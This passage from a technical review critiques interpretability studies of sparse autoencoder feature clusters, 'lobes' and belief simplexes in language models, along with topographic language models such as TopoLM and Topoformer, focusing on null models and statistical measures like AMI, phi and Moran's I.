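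A follow-up, Kendiukhov (2026), *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, comes closer to this by removing features in groups of three, chosen by biological pathway rather than by module. For features from the same pathway, the combined effect averaged 0.59 times the sum of the separate effects, so the features partly duplicated one another. But the only group that mixed two pathways had a similar ratio, 0.56, and one mixed group is not enough to show that features on the same subject overlap more than others.

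The follow-up also suggests that the 50 labeled features were not a representative sample. Kendiukhov removed 4,065 features of layer 5 one at a time, and 8 of the 20 whose removal affected the most later features had no database label.

Another of the companion papers appears to link co-activation to causal effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, removed features in one layer and listed the features in a later layer that changed. Between 91 and 95 percent of these were also on a list of later features with PMI links to the earlier layer, which Kendiukhov takes as validation of both methods. The PMI lists, however, included nearly every feature in the later layer:

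| Layers compared | Share of all active features on the PMI list | Share of causally affected features on the PMI list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 and 11 | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 and 17 | 91.8% | 91.7% |

Randomly chosen features would have overlapped with the PMI lists about as much. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that co-activation predicts causal influence.

### One variable cut into many features

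Related features may not represent separate concepts. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as temperatures, colors, years and days of the week. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for each concept lie along a smooth, low-dimensional shape called a *manifold*. Days of the week, for example, form a loop.

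The model uses these shapes. When the researchers moved its activations gradually from the typical position for one day to that for the next, its answer probabilities changed smoothly. This test changes the whole variable, so it provides more information about a group of features than removing one feature would.

SAEs tend to cover a manifold with many features, each active on part of it. On the manifold for years, some features responded to a particular decade, while others responded to a particular last digit, which recurs every ten years. A cluster of ten features on a map could therefore represent a single variable, and the number of features in the cluster would depend partly on the size of the SAE.

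Features for different parts of the same curve may not cluster together on the map, because their decoder vectors can be very different. Bhalla and colleagues tested which similarity measures would group such features, comparing five measures on three features each for colors, days and temperature. Decoder cosine and the correlation between activations both failed to recover the three groups. The clearest results came from the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and from an *Ising model*, which estimates how strongly each pair of features promotes or excludes each other after accounting for all the rest. The test covered only nine features, but the failure of decoder cosine is consistent with the structureless clouds in Geneformer.

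The Ising model can also use the fact that pieces of one variable often exclude each other. If a feature for Wednesday and one for Thursday are never active on the same token, their PMI is negative infinity. A graph like Kendiukhov's, which links only pairs with high PMI, would not link them, although they belong to the same variable. An Ising model would give them a strong negative connection and could put them in the same group.

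This method, applied to a whole SAE without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still call it a workaround, because many features respond to a mixture of things, which makes the groups less distinct.

### A map that did show families

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, obtained a UMAP plot with recognizable families of features from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Researchers had already studied its early layers neuron by neuron and found, for instance, families of neurons that detect the same curve at different angles.

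A *group crosscoder* is a variant of the SAE. It receives the network's activations for an image and has to predict the activations for 32 versions of that image, made from 16 rotations with and without a mirror flip. Each feature's decoder vector therefore has 32 blocks, one per version, and rearranging the blocks is equivalent to rotating or flipping the feature. Gorton defined the similarity of two features as

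S(i, j) = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g(fⱼ))

where fᵢ and fⱼ are the decoder vectors and g is any of the 32 rearrangements. Two detectors for the same curve at different angles can have a low cosine as they stand, but a high one once the right rearrangement lines them up.

The features formed clusters on the resulting map that largely matched the families researchers had proposed from looking at neurons. In one cluster, for small dents and corners, the features were arranged from rounded to angular shapes. The plot from an ordinary SAE trained on the same layer showed some order within families, but the boundaries between them were much less distinct.

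The match with earlier work is good evidence that the families are not just an artifact of UMAP. But the similarity measure was built to put rotated copies side by side, while the ordinary SAE's plot used plain cosine. Because both the dictionary and the measure changed, the comparison cannot show which made the families clearer. Gorton also ran UMAP twice, first to four dimensions and then to two, and each run can tighten clusters. The second run used the cosine between four-dimensional positions, which depends on where the origin lies, even though shifting the whole map would not change UMAP's loss.

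Some of Gorton's results do not depend on the map. Gorton compared the blocks within a single feature and found that a line detector responds the same way after half a turn, while a curve detector does so only after a full turn. A family of curve detectors again divides one continuous variable, the angle of the curve, into pieces. Gorton could join the pieces because rotations and flips of an image are known in advance. Researchers have no comparable list of transformations for most concepts in text or for the genes in a cell.

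## Testing for brain-like lobes among a language model's features

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE features in Gemma-2-2b that are active together also point in similar directions. They were looking for a counterpart to brain regions such as the auditory cortex, where neurons with related functions sit close together, and called their groups of features "lobes".

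### Grouping features by the text they appear in

Li and colleagues used an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 12. It had about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active on each token. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large collection of text and code, through the model and took up to four blocks of 256 tokens from each. They counted two features as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block, even on distant tokens.

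This criterion is much looser than the one in Kendiukhov's gene study, where two features had to be active on the same token. It can link features that are never active on the same token, such as one for Wednesday and one for Thursday, and features that share only the kind of document they occur in.

The researchers turned the counts into an affinity for each pair of features and applied *spectral clustering*. This method treats the affinities as link weights in a graph, computes a few coordinates for each feature so that strongly linked features get similar ones, and then groups the features by those coordinates. The user chooses the number of groups, so asking for two lobes will produce two lobes in any data. This step doesn't use the features' directions.

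### The phi coefficient

Li and colleagues tried five measures of affinity. The one whose lobes best matched the directions was the *phi coefficient*, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. Feature A is active in a₁ blocks and inactive in a₀, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for feature B. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks:

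| | B active | B inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A active | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A inactive | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Then φ = (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / 90,000 = 0.33. If the features were unrelated, they would coincide in about 10 blocks, and φ would be 0.

The *simple matching coefficient*, another of the five measures, is the share of blocks in which both features are active or neither is. It is 0.88 in this table and would still be 0.82 if the features were unrelated, because most of the matches are blocks where neither is active. Phi corrects for this, and rare features also inflate it less easily than they inflate pointwise mutual information (PMI). In the earlier example of two rare features that coincided once, PMI was 15.3, but φ is only 0.10.

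Phi is also biased, because it can be high only for features that are active about equally often. If one feature is active in 10 of the 1,000 blocks and another is active in those same 10 plus 490 others, phi is again only 0.10. Lobes based on phi may therefore partly separate rare features from common ones.

### A lobe for code and mathematics

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two lobes, the lobes were roughly equal in size. One was more active on code and mathematics, and the other on English text. With three lobes, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat logs and parliamentary debates, and one for scientific papers. All five affinity measures produced a code and mathematics lobe.

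To label the lobes, the researchers ran 10,000 documents through the model and recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block of text. They then compared the results across the document types in The Pile. This is a sound way to describe the lobes, but it doesn't test them independently, because grouping features that are active in the same documents will produce groups that favor certain documents.

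The published figure is a t-SNE plot of the decoder vectors, colored by lobe, and each color fills its own region. As evidence, it is less circular than the activation maps of Krug and colleagues, because the positions come from the vectors' directions and the colors come from co-occurrence counts. t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, but the main claim does not depend on the plot, because Li and colleagues also compared lobes and directions in the full space.

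### How closely lobes match directions

One comparison used a second set of clusters, which Li and colleagues made by applying spectral clustering to the cosines between decoder vectors. They measured the agreement between the two sets with *adjusted mutual information* (AMI):

AMI = (MI − E) / (H − E)

MI is the mutual information, or how much knowing a feature's label in one set reduces uncertainty about its label in the other. E is the MI expected by chance for groups of the same sizes, and H is the average entropy of the two sets of labels. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

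In the other comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier, on 80 percent of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder vector, then tested it on the rest. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each lobe, so always guessing the larger lobe would score no better than chance.

Li and colleagues plotted the results without giving exact values, but the AMI was roughly 0.06 and the accuracy roughly 0.8. They reported that the AMI was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled cluster labels, and that the accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions. They concluded that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke".

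An AMI of 0.06 is small. Two ways of splitting the features into equal halves have this AMI when they agree on about 64 percent of the features, compared with 50 percent by chance. The large number of standard deviations comes mainly from the number of features. With 16,384 features, shuffling the labels of such halves changes the AMI by only about 0.00006, so 64 percent agreement is about 920 standard deviations above chance. With 1,024 features, the same agreement would be about 58 standard deviations above chance.

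The figure also depends on the choice of statistic. Counting matching labels instead of computing AMI would put the same 64 percent agreement among 16,384 features about 36 standard deviations above chance. All these figures rule out coincidence, but none measures how strong the match is.

The classifier's accuracy is more impressive. It assigned about four in five features to the correct lobe, compared with about one in two for random directions. But the classifier learned the boundary from the lobe labels, which the cosine clustering did not use. Together, the two results suggest that a feature's direction contains considerable information about its lobe, but that the directions do not naturally cluster by lobe. The picture gives a stronger impression of separate lobes than these results support.

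### What "at coarse enough scale" concedes

In their abstract, Li and colleagues limit the claim to clusters "at coarse enough scale". The results of 954 and 74 standard deviations are for a division into a few large lobes, and the 50 percent baseline for random directions implies that the classifier chose between two lobes. They also tried dividing the features into as many as about 1,000 clusters, but the AMI stayed below 0.3 for every measure and every number of clusters. The study is therefore better evidence for a broad contrast between code and prose than for many specialized regions like those in the brain.

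Individual features also provide some evidence. For each feature, the researchers found its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity and computed the phi coefficient for each pair. Closer neighbors had higher phi coefficients, and the pattern was stronger in layer 12 than in layer 0. Features with similar directions therefore tend to appear in the same documents, even though the large groups match only loosely.

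### Stronger null models

Shuffled labels and random directions are weak null models because they remove every connection between a feature's direction and its activity, and some connection should exist in any SAE. A feature becomes active when the model's activation vector extends far enough along the feature's encoder direction, which often resembles its decoder vector.

Suppose the average activation on code differs from the average on prose by a vector δ. A feature whose encoder direction points partly along δ will tend to be more active on code, even if that direction is random. A linear classifier could then predict the feature's lobe by checking whether its decoder vector also points partly along δ. Li and colleagues replaced the directions with random ones after computing the lobes, which broke the link between a feature's direction and its lobe. A stronger null model would fix random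 directions first, record when those features were active, and then compute lobes.

The link is not exact. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a decoder vector can point in the right direction while its feature almost never becomes active, because other features are included in the sum instead. The stronger null model would show how much of the 80 percent accuracy the link explains.

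Researchers have used such demanding baselines to test other claims about SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. The constrained SAEs scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 compared with 0.72), and slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 compared with 0.72).

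Another option is to randomize the language model itself. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A second language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge where the feature was active. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model but differed more in small models. Unlike features from the trained models, those from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens and did not become more complex in later layers.

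Single-token features alone could produce a code lobe, since semicolons and curly brackets are common in code and rare in novels. Repeating the lobe analysis on a randomized Gemma would show whether the match between lobes and feature directions depends on anything the model learned.

Geometric patterns can also appear in controls that should not have them. Earlier papers reported perpendicular directions and polytopes (the many-dimensional counterparts of polygons) among a model's concepts for categories and hierarchies. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that these patterns occur practically everywhere, "even at places they should not".

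### Shared topics and shared computation

Even a lobe that survived a stronger null model might reflect only the topics of documents. A Python file contains brackets, indented lines, variable names and English comments. Features for all of these can be active in the same 256-token block, even if the model never combines them to compute anything.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show that co-occurrence alone can produce semantic clusters. They trained a small autoencoder on passages of Wikipedia, each represented as a list of 1s and 0s marking which of 10,000 common words appeared in it. The network had to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and then rebuild it. It received no information about word order and had no other task.

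When each word vector had 200 numbers, a UMAP plot of the network's vectors showed clusters for verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Overlapping vectors save space because related words help rebuild one another. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar vectors, the presence of one is evidence for the other. The network could rebuild "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in context, but hardly at all when each was the only word on the list.

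A language model also has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so the same pressure could push features for code toward one another. The word-list network is far simpler than Gemma, and Prieto and colleagues do not claim that their explanation covers everything in a language model. But it could account for lobes without assuming any specialized processing. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Li and colleagues say they have not explained why the structure forms.

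Prieto and colleagues also tested a case in which co-occurrence could not explain the geometry. They trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, such as northwest. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than any others. The network's city vectors still represented the cities' coordinates, and the researchers could read a map of the country from them.

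Ablation showed that the network used this map. Keeping only the part of the vectors that held the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing that part lowered it to 22 percent, about what guessing among four directions would give.

Li and colleagues did not ablate the lobes they found. As with Kendiukhov's modules, that would mean removing many features from one lobe at once and comparing the effect with that of removing equally active features from elsewhere. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) does intervene on groups of co-active features in Gemma 2 2B, but the groups are small and tied to particular tasks.

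### Searching for triangles in a model's activations

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) ran the same tests on real groups of features and on deliberately meaningless ones. The study looked for a specific shape. Suppose a text comes from a process with three hidden states, and a reader can only estimate which state the process is in. The reader's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and corresponds to a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and the center represents equal probabilities.

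With more states, the triangle becomes a *simplex* with more corners, and the probabilities are the point's *barycentric coordinates*. Earlier researchers had found these shapes in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known hidden states. Levinson looked for them in Gemma-2-9B, which was trained on ordinary text.

The search began with the 16,384 features of an SAE at layer 20. A clustering program divided their decoder vectors into 512 groups, and in a separate run into 768, so that the vectors in each group lay close to a low-dimensional space. For each candidate group, Levinson computed what its features jointly added to the residual stream and fitted simplexes with two to seven corners to the result. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 features each, looked enough like a simplex with at least three corners to test further.

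For the null model, Levinson assigned the features at random to groups with the same distribution of sizes and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screening. These groups passed the screening by chance, so they are a much harder comparison than random directions. Levinson also takes the fact that only three passed as a sign that the real clusters have low-dimensional structure, but this is less informative because the clustering program had selected the real clusters for that property.

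### Prediction and steering

A group of features can fill a triangle without representing a mixture of beliefs, because each feature may cover its own part of the triangle. Bhalla and colleagues call this pattern "tiling". To detect it, Levinson tested whether the barycentric coordinates predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster, using text near the corners of the simplex in one version of the test and text from its interior in another.

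The other main test was *steering*. Levinson had a language model describe the text at each corner, pushed Gemma's activations toward a chosen corner, and had another language model judge whether the text Gemma then wrote fit the description. A supporting check measured whether next-token predictions differed more between corners than within them.

| Test | Real clusters | Null clusters |
|---|---|---|
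| Predictions differ more between corners | 13 of 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Coordinates beat the best single feature | 5 of 13 | 0 of 3 |
| Steering scores | 0.118 to 0.419 (8 tested) | 0.150 to 0.358 |

All eight real clusters had steering scores above zero, but the best null cluster scored higher than seven of them. The averages were also nearly the same, 0.28 for real clusters and 0.26 for null ones. Levinson therefore does not treat most of the steering scores as confirmation. Without the null clusters, the steering scores would have looked encouraging and the supporting check would have looked like a perfect result.

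Levinson considers the prediction test the central result, but three null clusters are too few to make it convincing. If passing had nothing to do with whether a cluster was real, the five clusters that passed would still all be among the 13 real ones 29 percent of the time. Two of the null clusters, with 47 and 51 features, were also much larger than any real one, which made the test harder for them to pass, because the best of 51 features is likely to predict better than the best of six.

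The test does not fully rule out tiling either. If three features each mark a different kind of text, one feature can only separate its own kind from the other two, while the coordinates can separate all three. The coordinates would then predict better than any single feature, even though no text was a mixture. A fairer test would compare the coordinates with a model that uses all of the cluster's features at once.

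### The one cluster that passed both tests

Five clusters had a significant advantage in prediction. Only one of them, with six features, reached the steering test, where it scored higher than all the null clusters. The other four did not reach it because a language model could not recognize text from enough of their corners.

Levinson interprets the successful cluster's corners as third-person, first-person and second-person text. Near the corners, the cluster's coordinates predicted better than the best single feature for 98 percent of the tokens tested, but they did so for only 16 percent in the interior, where a true mixture should matter most. At each corner, a single feature accounts for at least 97 percent of the activity. The automatic descriptions of these three features mention programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases, not grammatical person.

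The second-person corner is especially doubtful. It accounted for 78 percent of the near-corner examples, but the language model that judged them could rarely recognize text from it. Levinson calls it a "phantom vertex" and finds the real steering effect between the first-person and third-person corners. That leaves only a line, which Levinson had excluded from the search because it is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

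## TopoLM: a language model trained to have a spatial layout

The transformers mapped so far learned without positions, and researchers added the layouts afterward. Rathi and colleagues instead gave every unit in their small language model, TopoLM, a fixed place on a grid before training, then trained the model to predict text while keeping the responses of nearby units similar. The positions were arbitrary, but the weights adapted to them. A patch on a TopoLM map is therefore a group of the network's own units, and its location is partly a result of training.

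### A grid for every block

TopoLM follows the design of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers that each contain an attention block and a feed-forward block. The blocks output vectors of 784 numbers instead of 768, because 784 units fill a 28 by 28 grid. Each of the 24 blocks has its own grid, whose units are the coordinates of the block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. The hidden feed-forward neurons are not on any grid.

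Every block adds coordinate 17 of its output to coordinate 17 of the residual stream. If that coordinate also had the same grid position in every block, the model could form one map and reuse it throughout. Rathi and colleagues saw this in a version of TopoLM with matching grids, where the same pattern of patches spread through the whole network. In the main model, they shuffled the positions separately for each block, so each block had to develop its own map.

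Because the grids are fixed, the order of the units also affects the training penalty. Swapping two residual-stream coordinates throughout the model would still leave its predictions unchanged, but it could put dissimilar units side by side and raise the penalty.

### The spatial loss for three units

The penalty for each block compares two lists. The list r holds the correlation between the activations of each pair of units over a batch of text, and the list d holds the inverse of each pair's distance on the grid. The *spatial loss* is

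SL = ½ (1 − corr(r, d))

where corr is the ordinary Pearson correlation. The loss is 0 if activation correlations rise exactly in line with inverse distance, 0.5 if the two are unrelated, and 1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. Distance here means the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets, so diagonal neighbors are one step apart.

Suppose units A, B and C are in a row at positions 0, 1 and 3:

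| Pair | Distance | Inverse distance (d) | Activation correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| B and C | 2 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 3 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.999, so the loss is almost 0. If B and C were swapped, the most similar pair would be the farthest apart, the correlation would be −0.87, and the loss would be 0.93. TopoLM's units cannot move, so training would have to change the weights until A responded more like its new neighbor.

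The loss depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their level. Correlations of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.73 would give the same loss as those in the table. So would 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01, although even adjacent units would then barely resemble each other. A low spatial loss therefore does not guarantee strong patches.

The training objective is the usual loss for next-token prediction plus 2.5 times the sum of the spatial losses. Rathi and colleagues chose 2.5 after an extensive search, because smaller values produced too little topography and larger ones made the model worse at its task.

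A grid of 784 units has 306,936 pairs, so calculating the loss for all of them at every training step would take a lot of compute. The researchers averaged the loss over five randomly chosen neighborhoods per block, each extending five units from its center in every direction. A complete neighborhood has 121 units and 7,260 pairs. The size and number of neighborhoods had little effect on the results.

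With this shortcut, the loss does not constrain the large-scale layout. Two units more than ten steps apart are never in the same neighborhood, so the loss does not penalize the model for forming several distant patches of units with the same preference.

By the end of training, the spatial losses of all 24 blocks added up to only 0.108. If every block contributed equally, the correlation between r and d within the neighborhoods would be about 0.99.

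### The vision models behind the loss

The spatial loss comes from models of the visual system called topographic deep artificial neural networks (TDANNs). In *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, Lee and DiCarlo (2019) gave the units in one layer of AlexNet random positions on a sheet. They penalized the network when the similarity between units' responses did not fall with distance as it does in recordings from the macaque visual cortex. The penalty stood in for the pressure on the brain to keep its wiring short. Units that preferred faces to other objects formed clusters.

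Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, applied the idea to nearly all layers of a larger image network. An earlier form of the loss required the correlation between two units' responses to match the inverse of the distance between them. On a small sheet, where all distances are short, a network could do this only by making its units respond almost identically. Margalit and colleagues therefore required only that the correlations and inverse distances rise and fall together across pairs of units. TopoLM uses their loss multiplied by one half.

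Their network reused the same weights at many places in the image, so changing one unit also changed distant ones, and smooth maps were unlikely to form from arbitrary positions. They first trained an ordinary network and rearranged its units until nearby ones responded similarly to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, replaced all the weights with random ones, and trained again with the spatial loss. TopoLM does not need this procedure, and its units have random positions.

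The vision model recognized objects with 43.9 percent accuracy, compared with 48.5 percent without the spatial loss. Margalit and colleagues also estimated the length of the fibers needed to connect active regions in successive layers. A stronger spatial loss shortened these hypothetical fibers, even though the loss does not measure their length. This supports the link between the spatial loss and wiring in a model of the brain, but TopoLM's positions do not affect how far signals travel in a computer.

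### Patches for verbs and nouns

Rathi and colleagues tested whether verbs and nouns activate different areas of TopoLM's spatial layout, as they do in parts of the human cortex. They reanalyzed brain scans of 22 people who had heard pairs of words and judged their similarity. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow. For each point on the left side of the cortex, they computed how much more strongly it responded to verbs than to nouns. They then gave the same words to TopoLM and made the same comparison for each unit.

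The human map was very smooth, with a Moran's I of 0.96. The researchers scored TopoLM twice, once with its original activations and once after blurring them to imitate an fMRI scan. The control was an otherwise identical model trained without the spatial loss.

| Model | Moran's I, original activations | Moran's I, blurred activations |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Control | 0.11 | 0.60 |

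The first column is good evidence that the spatial loss created a layout. Both models learned from the same text, but only TopoLM has clear verb and noun patches.

The patches also don't depend on the small words in the stimuli. The verbs followed "to" and the nouns followed "the", so a unit could have seemed to prefer verbs because it responded to "to". When Rathi and colleagues removed these words, the patches became more distinct.

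The human score is harder to compare with the others because Moran's I depends on a map's resolution. The earlier 4 by 4 grid, with one half positive and the other negative, had an I of 0.67. Dividing each square into four would leave the picture unchanged but raise Moran's I to 0.86, because a larger share of neighboring pairs would lie inside the two regions. The human map has 32,492 points, and each TopoLM grid has 784, so a difference between 0.96 and 0.48 could appear even if the patches had the same shape.

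The control's score of 0.11 is also puzzling, because Moran's I for 784 randomly arranged values would average about −0.001, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Rathi and colleagues explain in the appendix how they computed I, but not why the control scored above 0. They did rule out one possible cause by always using the complete maps, since setting weak preferences to zero would have created uniform areas and inflated I. The control scored nearly the same, 0.11 and 0.12, on two other sets of words, which suggests that the small excess comes from the analysis or the positions rather than from anything specific to verbs and nouns.

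### How much smoothness blurring adds

One point in an fMRI scan, called a voxel, combines signals from a large population of neurons. Before computing any preferences, Rathi and colleagues imitated this by replacing each unit's activation with a weighted average of its own and nearby activations. The weights followed a bell curve with a *full width at half maximum* of two grid steps, so a unit one step from the center had half the central weight. The unit itself contributes about 22 percent of the average, each side neighbor 11 percent and each diagonal neighbor 5.5 percent.

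Two adjacent blurred units therefore share much of their input, even if the original units have nothing in common. The paper does not calculate how much smoothness this creates, but the calculation is short. If the original values are independent noise, the correlation between two blurred values at a straight-line distance of s grid steps is

ρ = exp(−s² / 4σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the bell curve. A full width of two grid steps gives σ = 0.85 grid steps. The correlation is then 0.71 between side neighbors (s = 1) and 0.50 between diagonal neighbors (s = √2).

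Rathi and colleagues counted both kinds as neighbors when they computed Moran's I, and a grid has about as many diagonal pairs as side pairs. Blurred noise should therefore have an I of about 0.60, which is the control's score. (The match is approximate, because the researchers blurred activations and not finished maps of preferences.)

Blurring the activations is a reasonable way to compare a model with fMRI data, but it brings both TopoLM and the control, a network with no spatial training, closer to the human score. TopoLM's blurred score of 0.81 therefore has to be compared with the control's 0.60, not with 0. TopoLM's lead over the control shrinks from 0.37 with the original activations to 0.21 with the blurred ones.

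### Concrete and abstract words

In another fMRI study, 18 people silently read concrete nouns ("goose"), concrete verbs ("knit"), abstract nouns ("clue") and abstract verbs ("dwell"). Some brain areas responded differently to verbs and nouns, but only if the words were concrete.

TopoLM had a similar pattern. Without any blurring, its verb-noun maps had an I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract words. The spatial loss includes no information about parts of speech or concreteness, and both maps use the same units in the same positions. So the difference must depend on what the model learned about the words.

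However, the low score for abstract words could mean either that TopoLM distinguishes abstract verbs from abstract nouns with units scattered over the grid, or that it hardly distinguishes them at all. Moran's I does not separate these cases because it measures how preferences are arranged, not how strong they are.

A stronger null model would also help interpret the higher scores. Suppose someone divided the words into two groups at random. If a unit responded more to the first group, its neighbors probably would too, because training had made their activations similar. Over many random divisions, the correlation between two units' preferences would equal the correlation between their activations. Even a meaningless division would therefore produce patches in TopoLM, with an I roughly equal to the average correlation between neighbors.

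The control cannot reveal this effect because its neighboring units are not similar. A better test would compute I in TopoLM itself for many random divisions of the same words. If the verb and noun map were clearly smoother than the maps for these random divisions, that would show that the distinction is an important part of the layout, and not just one of many contrasts that look smooth because neighboring units are similar.

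### Sentences, scrambled words and nonsense

Rathi and colleagues also looked for a counterpart to the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of made-up words. They gave TopoLM 160 of each and marked the units that responded significantly more to the sentences. They started each cluster with the most selective unit and kept adding the most selective neighboring unit until the preference was no longer significant. They discarded clusters of fewer than ten units.

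TopoLM had several such clusters, and most responded similarly to new material. The brain responds most strongly to normal sentences, less to scrambled real words and "Jabberwocky" sentences (normal grammar with invented content words), and least to scrambled invented words. TopoLM responded more to normal sentences than to Jabberwocky sentences or scrambled invented words, but not more than to scrambled real words. The control did not match the brain either, so Rathi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to transformers in general.

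In EPFL's *A new AI language model that mimics the organization of the brain* (2025), Martin Schrimpf, who heads the research group, says TopoLM's clusters "functionally match" activity in the human brain. The claim is fair for the contrast between concrete verbs and nouns, but the language clusters match only in part. The study did not ablate any clusters, so it does not show what TopoLM uses them for.

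Rathi and colleagues also point out that TopoLM, unlike the brain, has no continuous sheet. Each block has a separate grid, so a patch in one block cannot border a patch in another. The group's later model, described in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), uses a single sheet.

### What the layout costs

The researchers compared TopoLM and the control on three standard tests. BLiMP tests a model's grammar by checking whether it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in a pair than to the unacceptable one. Both models received extra training for GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brain-Score measures how well a model's activations predict recorded brain activity.

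| Test | TopoLM | Control |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Rathi and colleagues conclude that the layout comes at "virtually no cost". The GLUE and Brain-Score results support this, since TopoLM did better on GLUE and the average difference on Brain-Score is not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the spatial loss, which they kept during the extra training, improved the GLUE results by reducing overfitting.

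TopoLM did worse on grammar, scoring 0.71 on BLiMP compared with 0.76 for the control. Guessing would give 0.50, so the drop is about a fifth of the control's advantage over chance. TopoLM was also worse at predicting text, the task both models were trained for. Its loss on new text was 3.075 (a perplexity of 21.6), compared with 2.966 (19.4) for the control. The decline is modest for a model of the brain, but developers of language models would normally want to avoid an 11 percent increase in perplexity.

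Brain-Score cannot show whether TopoLM's layout resembles the brain's. It fits a regression that can combine a block's units in any way, so shuffling their positions would not change the score.

### Topoformer: pooling neighbors instead of adding a loss

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) creates topography without a spatial loss by changing the attention block so that nearby units have to work together. The model has only one attention head per layer, with the coordinates of its queries and keys arranged on square grids.

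In ordinary attention, each query coordinate multiplies the key coordinate with the same number, and the score is the sum of these products. In *spatial querying*, each key coordinate multiplies the sum of a small pool of nearby query coordinates:

score = q M kᵀ

Here q and k are the query and key as rows of numbers, and M is a fixed table of 0s and 1s that determines which query coordinates belong to each pool. Suppose the query is (2, 1, 0) and the key is (1, 0, 3). The ordinary score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 2. If the pools contain coordinates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, the pooled query is (3, 1, 2) and the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 3 = 9.

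Two adjacent query coordinates on a large grid belong to nearly the same pools. Changing either one affects the score in nearly the same way, so training pushes their weights in similar directions. This resembles a self-organizing map, where neighboring prototypes move toward the same inputs.

*Spatial reweighting* changes the matrix at the end of the attention block, which ordinarily connects every value coordinate to every output coordinate. Binhuraib and colleagues kept only the connections between nearby positions. They also had to start with large, positive weights to get strong topography. With such weights, each output is a kind of local average, and neighboring outputs share many inputs. The outputs are therefore somewhat smooth even before training, as a random map would be after blurring.

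Binhuraib and colleagues first trained one-layer models to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. Accuracy was 83 percent for an ordinary transformer, 81 percent with spatial querying and 75 percent with both changes. Larger query pools lowered accuracy and produced weaker maps, which they attribute to the information lost by combining so many queries.

They then trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Its average GLUE score was 75.3, compared with 76.9 for an ordinary model with one head per layer and 78.1 for one with several heads. So part of the drop from 78.1 to 75.3 comes from using a single head, and the rest comes from the spatial changes.

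### Eight language tests and five brains

To find out what the Topoformer maps represent, Binhuraib and colleagues used eight sets of 76 sentences, each contrasting two kinds of sentence, and mapped which kind each unit responded to more strongly. The keys in the last layer had strong, smooth patches for four contrasts: intact versus scrambled sentences, living versus nonliving subjects, concrete versus abstract meanings, and visual versus motor meanings. The patterns differed between contrasts.

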